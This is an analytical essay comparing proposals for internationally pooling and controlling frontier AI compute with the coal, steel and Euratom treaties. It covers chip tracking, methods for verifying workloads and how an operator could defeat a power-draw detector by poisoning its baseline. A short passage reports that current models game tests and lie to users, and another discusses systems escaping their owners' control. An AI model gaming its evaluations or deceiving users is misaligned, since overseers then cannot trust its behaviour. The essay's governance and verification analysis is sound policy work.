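The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy starts from the concern that once AI could outperform people at most economically valuable work, every state would be under pressure to drop human oversight, even if all of them had equally good models. A state that handed its factories, ministries and army over to AI would pull ahead of one that kept people in charge.

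The author doubts that a treaty with inspectors could stop it, partly because software is improving so fast. By the proposal's estimates, better training methods make a given set of chips about three times as effective each year, and improvements after training triple that again, for a combined gain of roughly ten times. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The author also points to the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed some 40,000 people to develop them.

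Under the proposal, member states would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. It would track chips from the factory to approved sites and concentrate most training and inference compute in very few places, beginning with the largest existing data centres. Research above a set amount of compute could take place only there, and the organisation would lower the threshold as software improved. It would monitor everything its AI systems exchanged with the outside world, and members would share the technologies the research produced. Once conditions were calmer, states would regain control of more of the compute for running approved models. Quotas based on population and need would divide it so that the current leader did not keep its advantage permanently.

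This goes much further than the 1951 treaty, which left the mines with their owners and let the High Authority share out coal only in a serious shortage. The proposal mainly borrows the Community's form of government. The executive would have strong powers at first and some protection from national and industrial lobbying, so that it could act quickly. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The executive could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as building safer systems and defences against misuse. The High Authority needed no such rule because it ran no mines or steelworks.

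A large enough minority of member states could also vote to pause AI development even if the executive wanted to continue. The proposal compares this to the Council of Ministers' power to constrain the High Authority. But the Council's refusal of production quotas in 1959 let the mines keep producing, whereas the states' vote would pause AI development.

The organisation would punish violations by cutting off a state's access, first to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to general compute. Each step would need a larger vote. The member states would separately hold remote off-switches for the chips. The author suggests that about 30 per cent of them, acting together, should be able to shut down a data centre, which would be any six states in an organisation of 20. The low threshold is meant to stop a group of states from shielding a dangerous project, though the author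 would accept a higher one, possibly above half.

As a last resort, a state with the means could attack the data centres with conventional missiles, so members would build them far from cities. This builds on an earlier idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one of them dominate the rest. States could also attack the organisation itself if someone captured it. Under the coal and steel treaty, members could at most withhold money due to a state that broke the rules and close their markets to it.

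Under the proposal, France, Britain and the European Union would begin, perhaps with only the Benelux countries, and then bring in countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. The aim is to include the United States and China. The European states would also announce in advance what kinds of AI development outside a common framework they would treat as a threat, and would make their nuclear forces harder to disable. If others went ahead with such development, the responses would escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, and then to missile strikes. Schuman's proposal, by contrast, offered West Germany something Adenauer already wanted.

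The author cites the 1950s to answer the objection that such an agreement would take a decade. The Six signed a treaty eleven months after the Declaration, and it came into force fifteen months later. States that saw an immediate threat to their existence might move faster. The author also responds to the objection that a missile strike on an American data centre could start a nuclear war, noting that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without nuclear retaliation. That is weak evidence, because Ukraine was defending itself in a war that had already begun, while France would be attacking an ally. The author admits being unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

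### One laboratory for the world

In October 2023 Hausenloy and two colleagues, one of them Andrea Miotti of the London AI company Conjecture, proposed that a single institution do all advanced AI research and that it be illegal for anyone else to do it. They feared that systems could become dangerous during training, before any auditor had seen them, and concluded that only a monopoly with constant oversight would be safe.

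Governments that joined would order cloud computing companies to block any training run above a fixed size. The paper suggests a cap of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Members would check one another's enforcement and refuse to sell AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The cap would have to fall as algorithms improved, for the same reason as in the 2026 strategy.

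The consortium would work at a single highly secure site, perhaps in a country such as Singapore that has good relations with both the United States and China. Its researchers would first try to build systems as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and would move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. Any state could join and share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. But the more nationalities the laboratory included, the harder it would be to keep its work secret, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many states join the ban while only selected researchers do the most advanced work.

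The proposal does not say how members would vote, and it explicitly leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. It suggests the ban could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries. *Taking control* (2023), a longer policy paper, repeats the plan and would also have the consortium prevent others from illegally developing advanced AI. The nearest precedent in the history of the Six is the 1956 plan of Monnet's Action Committee for a community that would own all nuclear fuel, which the governments did not adopt.

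*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took a more cautious view of a shared laboratory, which it called a CERN for AI. It suggested that rival states could build trust by raising their contributions in small steps, each waiting for the other to match its last increase, and that this might eventually calm an arms race. But it warned that an oppressive government might take control of the laboratory and monopolize the technology. It also argued that nobody had yet designed a way to govern the laboratory that would satisfy all the participants.

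### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib would leave other laboratories free to compete. They worry about a race between two powers. If one seems about to gain permanent military superiority, the other has a reason to attack while it still can. This is another case of the commitment problem, in which the state losing the race faces a shrinking share. They reject disarmament because a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, while a state that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and economic growth it might have brought.

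Goldstein and Salib's proposal relies on the fact that model weights can be copied. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once and at almost no cost. But neither could trust the other to do this, since a government might hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to merge a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, into a laboratory they call OpenSeek. It would have the highest pay, the largest stock of chips and the AI investment of both governments. As long as it stayed ahead of everyone else, neither country would need to worry that the other was hiding a better model.

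The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values. The two governments would divide inference compute roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies of it. If the chips in Epoch's October 2025 count were all used for inference, an equal division would give each country 655,000, and the United States would have to give up about 424,000, or 39 per cent of its own.

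The essay does not explain who would run OpenSeek or what would happen if the two governments disagreed. France and West Germany settled such questions in a treaty of a hundred articles, which they negotiated with four other states while the United States pressed both to agree. Goldstein and Salib also assume that equal models and compute would end the race, but the 2026 strategy denies this.

### A partnership of middle powers

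The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues came out of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, co-wrote it. It is meant for what they call bridge powers, countries with some good researchers and compute but not enough to compete alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese systems, but their owners may then raise the price, copy its data or cut off its access. Without those systems, its economy and army fall behind.

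The case for pooling rests on the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses the result or ten do. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost about 6.6 billion dollars in 2028, up from half a billion in 2025. Ten countries sharing that run equally would pay about 660 million each. The projection extends a past growth rate of 2.4 times a year and should be treated with caution, according to a note in the blueprint. A laboratory also needs many runs and experiments to stay near the frontier.

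*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European states already pool publicly owned supercomputers. Since 2024, EuroHPC has been adapting them for AI training and offering them to European users through centres called AI Factories. The blueprint also includes five planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Most of the chips would still come from American companies, so the partnership would reduce its members' dependence on the United States without ending it.

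The blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers as having ties outside the United States and China. That includes anyone born elsewhere, even if they have spent their whole career in California. Governments might try to recruit these people, but the figure is little evidence of how many would come.

The partnership would have a few main sites and appointed leaders who could act without a long search for consensus, while member states kept oversight. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people and receive rights to use the models. The partnership is closer to Airbus, a joint manufacturer that European governments backed because none of their national manufacturers could compete with the Americans. Unlike the coal and steel treaty, it would not put existing companies under common rules, and Abecassis and colleagues do not propose it as a way of preventing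 war among the members.

### Designs that the United States would lead

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies that borrows from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and every founding member would have access to kill switches and hold part of the encrypted weights.

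In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI. It would operate alongside national regulation, an inspection agency and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states would get the best chips only if they accepted controls on large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that plans like this depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough for a treaty, such as chips that measure their own use and methods for proving what a data centre has trained without revealing its secrets.

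### What governments and firms have done

No government has put its AI companies under an authority like any of these. The United States and China have each gathered their own partners. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. In a speech there a year later, President Xi Jinping said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These plans would share technology, mostly with developing countries, without giving anyone power over Chinese companies.

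In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration with allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. It covers the same supply chain that a compute pool would, but it creates no body that can overrule its signatories, and one of its aims is to reduce reliance on China.

In May 2026 OpenAI called for an international body on AI that the United States would lead and China would join. The following month, the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Seven months earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had listed service denial among the risks of relying on imported models.

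Trump and Xi agreed to something much more modest in Washington that September, a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

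The channel needs information that neither government reliably has. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary from October 2026, that no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September does not require it either. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, while its British counterpart has almost 90 million. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies and has no central testing institute. The High Authority, by contrast, could demand figures directly from any steelworks and fine it for refusing.

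On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, but said there should be no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a broader remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts and Bessent's statement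 that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. At the summit, Trump told the other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The dialogue does not seem to have held a separate session by 21 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

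## How far the coal, steel and atomic model fits frontier AI

The High Authority counted coal and steel in tonnes, and Euratom's inspectors account for plutonium in grams. An authority for frontier AI would begin by counting chips. According to Stanford HAI (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. An authority could easily register every new chip as it left the factory, whereas the High Authority had to collect its figures from hundreds of mines and mills.

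### Finding the chips

Chips that have already left the factory are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and sorted their measures by purpose: tracking new chips, watching known sites and finding hidden ones. They think finding hidden sites will become impossible before the other two. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace all but about a million of the rest. But researchers have matched only about 15 per cent of all the chips to specific buildings.

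Smuggling shows that there are large gaps in current records of where AI chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence came from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Euratom's inspectors can compare the sender's and receiver's records in the same way, and they can then visit both plants.

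The smaller a site is, the less it shows from outside. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

| Chips at the site (H100 equivalents) | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

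Their limit of 10 megawatts rests on one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four in its sample below it. Intelligence agencies may detect more, but a state that deliberately hid its chips would also be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, but better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed to train an AI system of a given ability. The proposal modelled on the Community assumes that this number falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in a year, which is about the limit of what satellites can reliably find. Inspectors could still monitor the newest systems, which would need huge sites, but they could lose track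 of systems that match the previous year's best. That might be good enough if states mainly feared falling behind one another, but not if they feared what any system above a certain ability could do.

### Checking what the chips do

Records of steel tonnage did not show how buyers used the steel, and a list of data centres would not show what their chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six ways to check what chips are doing. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached outside them, either to intercept the data that passes between chips or to measure things like electric current. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using these three with little preparation, but operators will probably be able to get round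 the technical ones until much more research is done.

Some of that research has begun. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector trained only on permitted activity (a model answering prompts, or the chip idling) flagged whatever looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, although Kimpson had disguised the training in five ways. On a separate test day it found all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

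Kimpson tested one chip running a small model, and assumed a cheat who did not adapt the disguises to the detector. The more serious weakness is that the inspector has to make the baseline recording on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector will treat training as normal. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the data that set the alarm level, the detector missed all of one disguised run and gave no sign of a fault. It still caught an openly labelled example of training, so testing it that way did not reveal the problem. An inspector would therefore need full control of the site while recording, which is more than Euratom's right of access gives its inspectors.

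Even a perfect record of chips would miss a stolen model, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counts trained models, data and algorithms as inherently hard to control for this reason. Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs is the closest precedent. A thief would still need chips to run the model for millions of users, so an authority that tracked chips could limit mass use of a stolen model. It could do much less about a few hundred copies running in a rented building.

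### A military exemption

Euratom's safeguards remained useful even though Adenauer let France keep its defence plants outside them. Power reactor fuel contains a few per cent uranium-235 and a bomb normally about 90 per cent, so civil and military material usually differ by the time a government wants to build weapons. The other five members also did not expect France to attack them.

Computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on checking data centres. An operator can switch a data centre from commercial to military work without rebuilding anything, and the same general-purpose model may serve both.

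Suppose the United States and China each exempted a tenth of the chips that Abecassis and colleagues list for October 2025. About 108,000 chips in the United States and 23,000 in China would then be unmonitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but with these exemptions the ban would have very little effect. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so China's exempt chips, running at half speed, would reach the limit in about a day. In about three weeks, they could repeat the computation that outside researchers think went into GPT-4.

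A narrower exemption might keep more of the pool intact. Members could agree to carry out all large training runs under inspection, and each government could then copy the finished model to a closed military site and adapt it there. The authority could not inspect the adapted version, but it would still know roughly how capable the original was. Small specialised military systems would escape inspection in any case, since rules on compute are a poor way to catch them.

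The narrower exemption would probably be acceptable to allies, for the same reasons that Euratom's was. Between the United States and China, it would exempt most of what each fears from the other. But neither government is likely to join without any exemption, because no army would let a rival's inspectors see its newest systems.

### Votes without a common protector

France and West Germany were both under American protection, and McCloy could tell Adenauer that an offer was final. Nobody has that authority over both Washington and Beijing. The pool's defenders can answer that enemies have accepted strict controls without a protector over them. Their best example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, much of which the United States and the Soviet Union wrote together.

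The Non-Proliferation Treaty also became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. Two decades earlier, in 1946, the United States had proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI will come before the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

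The coal and steel treaty's voting rule would make China suspicious of an AI pool in this way. Under Article 28, a majority of the ministers normally had to include a state with at least a fifth of the Community's output. If the rule used compute instead of output, with about 75 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the European Union, only the United States would qualify, so a majority would normally need its vote.

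In 1952, 25 combinations of the six ministers could approve a measure. Five of these left out France and another five left out West Germany, so neither country had a veto. Under the same rules, an AI council of six members, counting the European Union as one, would have 16 combinations that could approve a measure. All 16 would include the United States, which would therefore have a veto, while China's vote would count for no more than the smallest member's. The tie-breaking rule, which required the votes of two large producers, could never apply because the United States would be the only one.

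The result depends on what one counts. The shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers known computer clusters and is not a full census. The table adds two newer counts by Epoch AI and one based on power consumption from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

| Measure | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by country, 2025 | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
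| Compute delivered since 2022, including China's own chips | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Power consumption of the chips | About 11% | Europe 2031 |

None of these brings China's share to a fifth. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so even the highest estimate of smuggling, 1.6 million, would add only about nine percentage points to China's 5 per cent. Article 28 measured output by value, and by that measure China's share might be even lower, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

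Countries' shares of AI computing power could change faster than their shares of steel did, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock grew at that rate for a year, China could raise its share from 15 to 20 per cent by getting 23 per cent of the computing power added. It is not on course to do so, as Huawei, its leading chip designer, will probably make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

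An AI treaty could set a lower threshold than the one-fifth that suited coal and steel, industries with two large producers. At 10 per cent, China would qualify on some measures, and the United States and China could break ties together, as France and West Germany could. But the United States would be giving equal standing to a rival with a fifth of its compute, and would want something substantial in return.

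### What the leading power would gain

In 1952 West Germany gained equal standing, and the Ruhr Authority and the limits on German steel ended. China is the closest modern equivalent to West Germany, because the United States restricts its supply of advanced chips much as the Allies once restricted German steelmaking. The United States is in France's position, since it could trade its controls for a permanent say in China's industry.

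But Monnet proposed the trade because he expected France to lose its controls anyway. American export controls leak, yet the American lead in chips is still growing. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. If the American government expects its controls to work better in two years, it has little reason to bargain them away now.

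The American lead in models looks weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is right, the chip controls have given the United States a very large lead in hardware but only a small one in models. An American government that cared mostly about models might decide it was already in Monnet's position.

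The United States could offer China chips in return for inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace sweeping export bans, which would also let American companies sell more. Access to chips would then be an incentive to join, as access to coke was in 1951. A steelworks burns its coke within weeks, so a supplier can quickly stop a member that breaks the rules. But chips run for years, and a government that left the pool would keep the ones it had. Several proposals therefore include remote off-switches, which a buyer would have good reason to distrust.

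Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led jointly by the United States and China, to ban large training runs. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and some useful AI, expose secrets to inspectors, and suffer losses in its industry and financial markets. They think this is worthwhile because they believe the AI race could end in human extinction. West Germany's gains were visible on the day the coal and steel treaty came into force, whereas the United States would gain protection from a danger that many of its own officials doubt.

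### Private firms and a 1 per cent levy

The coal and steel treaty left firms with their owners, and an AI treaty could do the same. It would also cover fewer firms. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A few resident inspectors at each company could oversee a larger share of the industry than the High Authority's whole staff did.

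These firms would also be very hard to overrule. The Ruhr's industrialists had enough influence to make Adenauer bargain for every percentage point of their coal, and their companies were small compared with Amazon or Microsoft. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to expect resistance, which is that compute is easy to measure and withhold, so owners tend to restrict access to it and rarely pool it.

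The 1951 treaty could define its scope with a list of products, but it is also unclear which firms an AI treaty should cover. The company that trains a model often rents its chips from another, and Epoch AI finds that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not use most of the world's AI compute. An authority that supervised only the developers would therefore miss most of the chips, while one that supervised every chip owner would also have to oversee advertising systems, search engines and thousands of rented servers.

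Secrecy would be a bigger problem for frontier AI than it was for coal and steel. The High Authority's inspectors learned a firm's costs and customers, and a leak could embarrass the firm or lose it some sales. A leak of a model's weights would give away the product itself. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that can confirm a claim about a training run without revealing the model or the data, but many of these do not exist yet.

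Funding the authority looks easier. AI has no tonnage to tax, but a levy could fall on capital spending instead. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026, by the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. A levy of 1 per cent, the usual ceiling under the 1951 treaty, would raise about 7.25 billion dollars.

This is nearly 500 times the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI, but only about a third of the 20.6 billion dollars that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading computing cluster of 2028. A levy on this scale could pay for a very thorough inspectorate, but not for a joint laboratory that kept up with the companies.

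The estimate has several weaknesses. Capital spending includes warehouses and offices, and it can fall sharply in a bad year. Companies could avoid some of the levy by leasing. All four companies are American, so one member's firms would pay everything, whereas mines and mills in every member country paid the High Authority. A levy on the whole industry would spread the burden and raise more, perhaps $10 billion, since Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to a trillion dollars a year. In either case, Congress would have to let an international body tax American companies directly.

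### Twenty-six months

The coal and steel treaty came into force a little over 26 months after Schuman's proposal. METR, an American research group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimate that such measures have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, task length would double six times in 26 months, a 64-fold increase that would take a system from a day's work to about three months' work.

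The estimate depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. At one doubling every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, the increase would be about 13-fold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can be sure that the trend still holds. The measure also comes mostly from software tasks, which are an uncertain guide to how dangerous or useful a system is in other areas.

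Even the slower pace would cause trouble for a treaty as hard to amend as the 1951 one. Steel did not change enough in two years for this to matter, but a limit on training runs could be out of date before the last parliament had voted on it. The authority would therefore need the power to change the limit on its own. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to be changed with the agreement of a small number of governments. Other members would find it harder to trust a small group with that much discretion.

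Delay would also change the bargain, as the Korean War did in 1950. A government whose models were improving quickly might raise its demands from one meeting to the next. The parties could freeze large training runs while they talked, but they would need to verify the freeze, and the methods for doing so are not yet ready.

### A product its owners might not control

Frontier AI raises a problem that neither treaty had to deal with, because a system's owners may not be able to make it do what they intend. Steel does not act on its own, and although a reactor can run out of control, engineers know how and why that happens.

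Scher and colleagues explain that engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line, and that nobody can read the trained weights to find out what the system is aiming at, or edit them by hand to give it a different aim. Today's models sometimes exploit loopholes in the tests they are given or lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They were giving opinions about a system nobody has built, so the result mainly shows that the worry is common among people who know the field.

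This limits what inspection can achieve in an AI pool. Euratom checks that operators use nuclear material as they declared. An AI developer could declare a training run honestly, let inspectors watch all of it, and still produce a system that it could not control. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors can prove that a run used fewer than a set number of operations, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. Euratom's founders could regulate radiation doses, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

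Sharing may also make matters worse. Schuman wanted the pool to expand production, and cheap coke for everyone did no harm. But if all members ran copies of one AI model, a hidden fault in it would affect them all. Equal access also brings a risk if members keep competing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study by Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races and found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In their model, spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. A pool that gave the United States and China equal models but left both free to improve them could produce such a race. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would avoid this only as long as nobody outside it could build better models.

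The danger from AI could make cooperation easier in one respect, because a system that escaped its owner's control would threaten the owner as well as the rival. France, by contrast, feared German steel only because of what a German government might do with it. With AI, each side would benefit if inspectors found the other's mistakes, and the United States and China could have a common threat like the one the Six saw in the Soviet Union. The two governments would first have to believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

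### Allies, middle powers, or the United States and China

An American-led pool of allies would recreate most of the conditions of 1950. Its members would have a common protector and long experience of working together. With Taiwan as a partner, the pool would also contain the firms that the chip supply depends on. Koopmanschap and Barten name TSMC; the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits; and the three producers of advanced memory chips, two South Korean and one American.

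The main difference is that the United States, the members' protector, stood outside the 1951 treaty but would be by far the largest producer in an AI pool. Its allies would want a guarantee that it could not cut them off, as it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. On the 1951 model, that guarantee would require an authority that could overrule the American government in a shortage, and no administration has shown any sign of accepting one. Common safety tests, a shared register of chips and long-term contracts for access are realistic. They would make AI safer and the allies' supply more dependable, but they would not prevent a war between members, because none of these countries expects to fight another.

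Middle powers could meet as rough equals, so the High Authority's form of government would suit them better. But they lack scale. The six G7 countries other than the United States had under 6 per cent of the chips in Abecassis and colleagues' count. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier with far less money than the leaders, and that Meta has struggled despite its many chips. These examples show that money is not everything, but not that a group of governments would spend it as well as a company.

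An article in Lawfare argues that Europe needs the ability to build its own frontier model but does not need the model itself. European states would use open-weight models, share computing resources and data, keep the people needed to build a model, and decide in advance what kind of foreign pressure would make them start building. This resembles the spare capacity that armies pay arms factories to maintain. It would cost much less than building a joint model, but Europe might discover only in an emergency that the reserve is too small.

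Governments also disagree about the purpose of a shared laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a "CERN for AI" and sorted the existing ideas into five concepts. Similar disagreements hurt Euratom's reactor programme. A middle-power pool is the most likely of the three to be created, and it would probably look more like Urenco, with a few governments, one company and a narrow purpose. It would give its members some independence but have little influence on the rivalry between the two leaders.

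The argument that pooling prevents war applies mainly to the United States and China, the two countries the model fits worst. Neither has lost a war to the other, no ally has power over both, and the voting rule would favour one of them. A military exemption would leave out much of the danger, and the checks that might replace trust have worked on a single chip in a laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten did not try to model how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

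Euratom is a more useful precedent here than the High Authority, because the IAEA makes its own checks alongside Euratom's inspectors. American and Chinese agencies could each supervise their own companies in a similar way, while the other country verified the results. This would be more likely if sensors worked across a whole data centre, if the United States concluded that the chip controls were failing, or if an accident frightened both governments. In the meantime, each government could declare its largest data centres to the other, since satellites can already check most sites of that size without anyone's permission.
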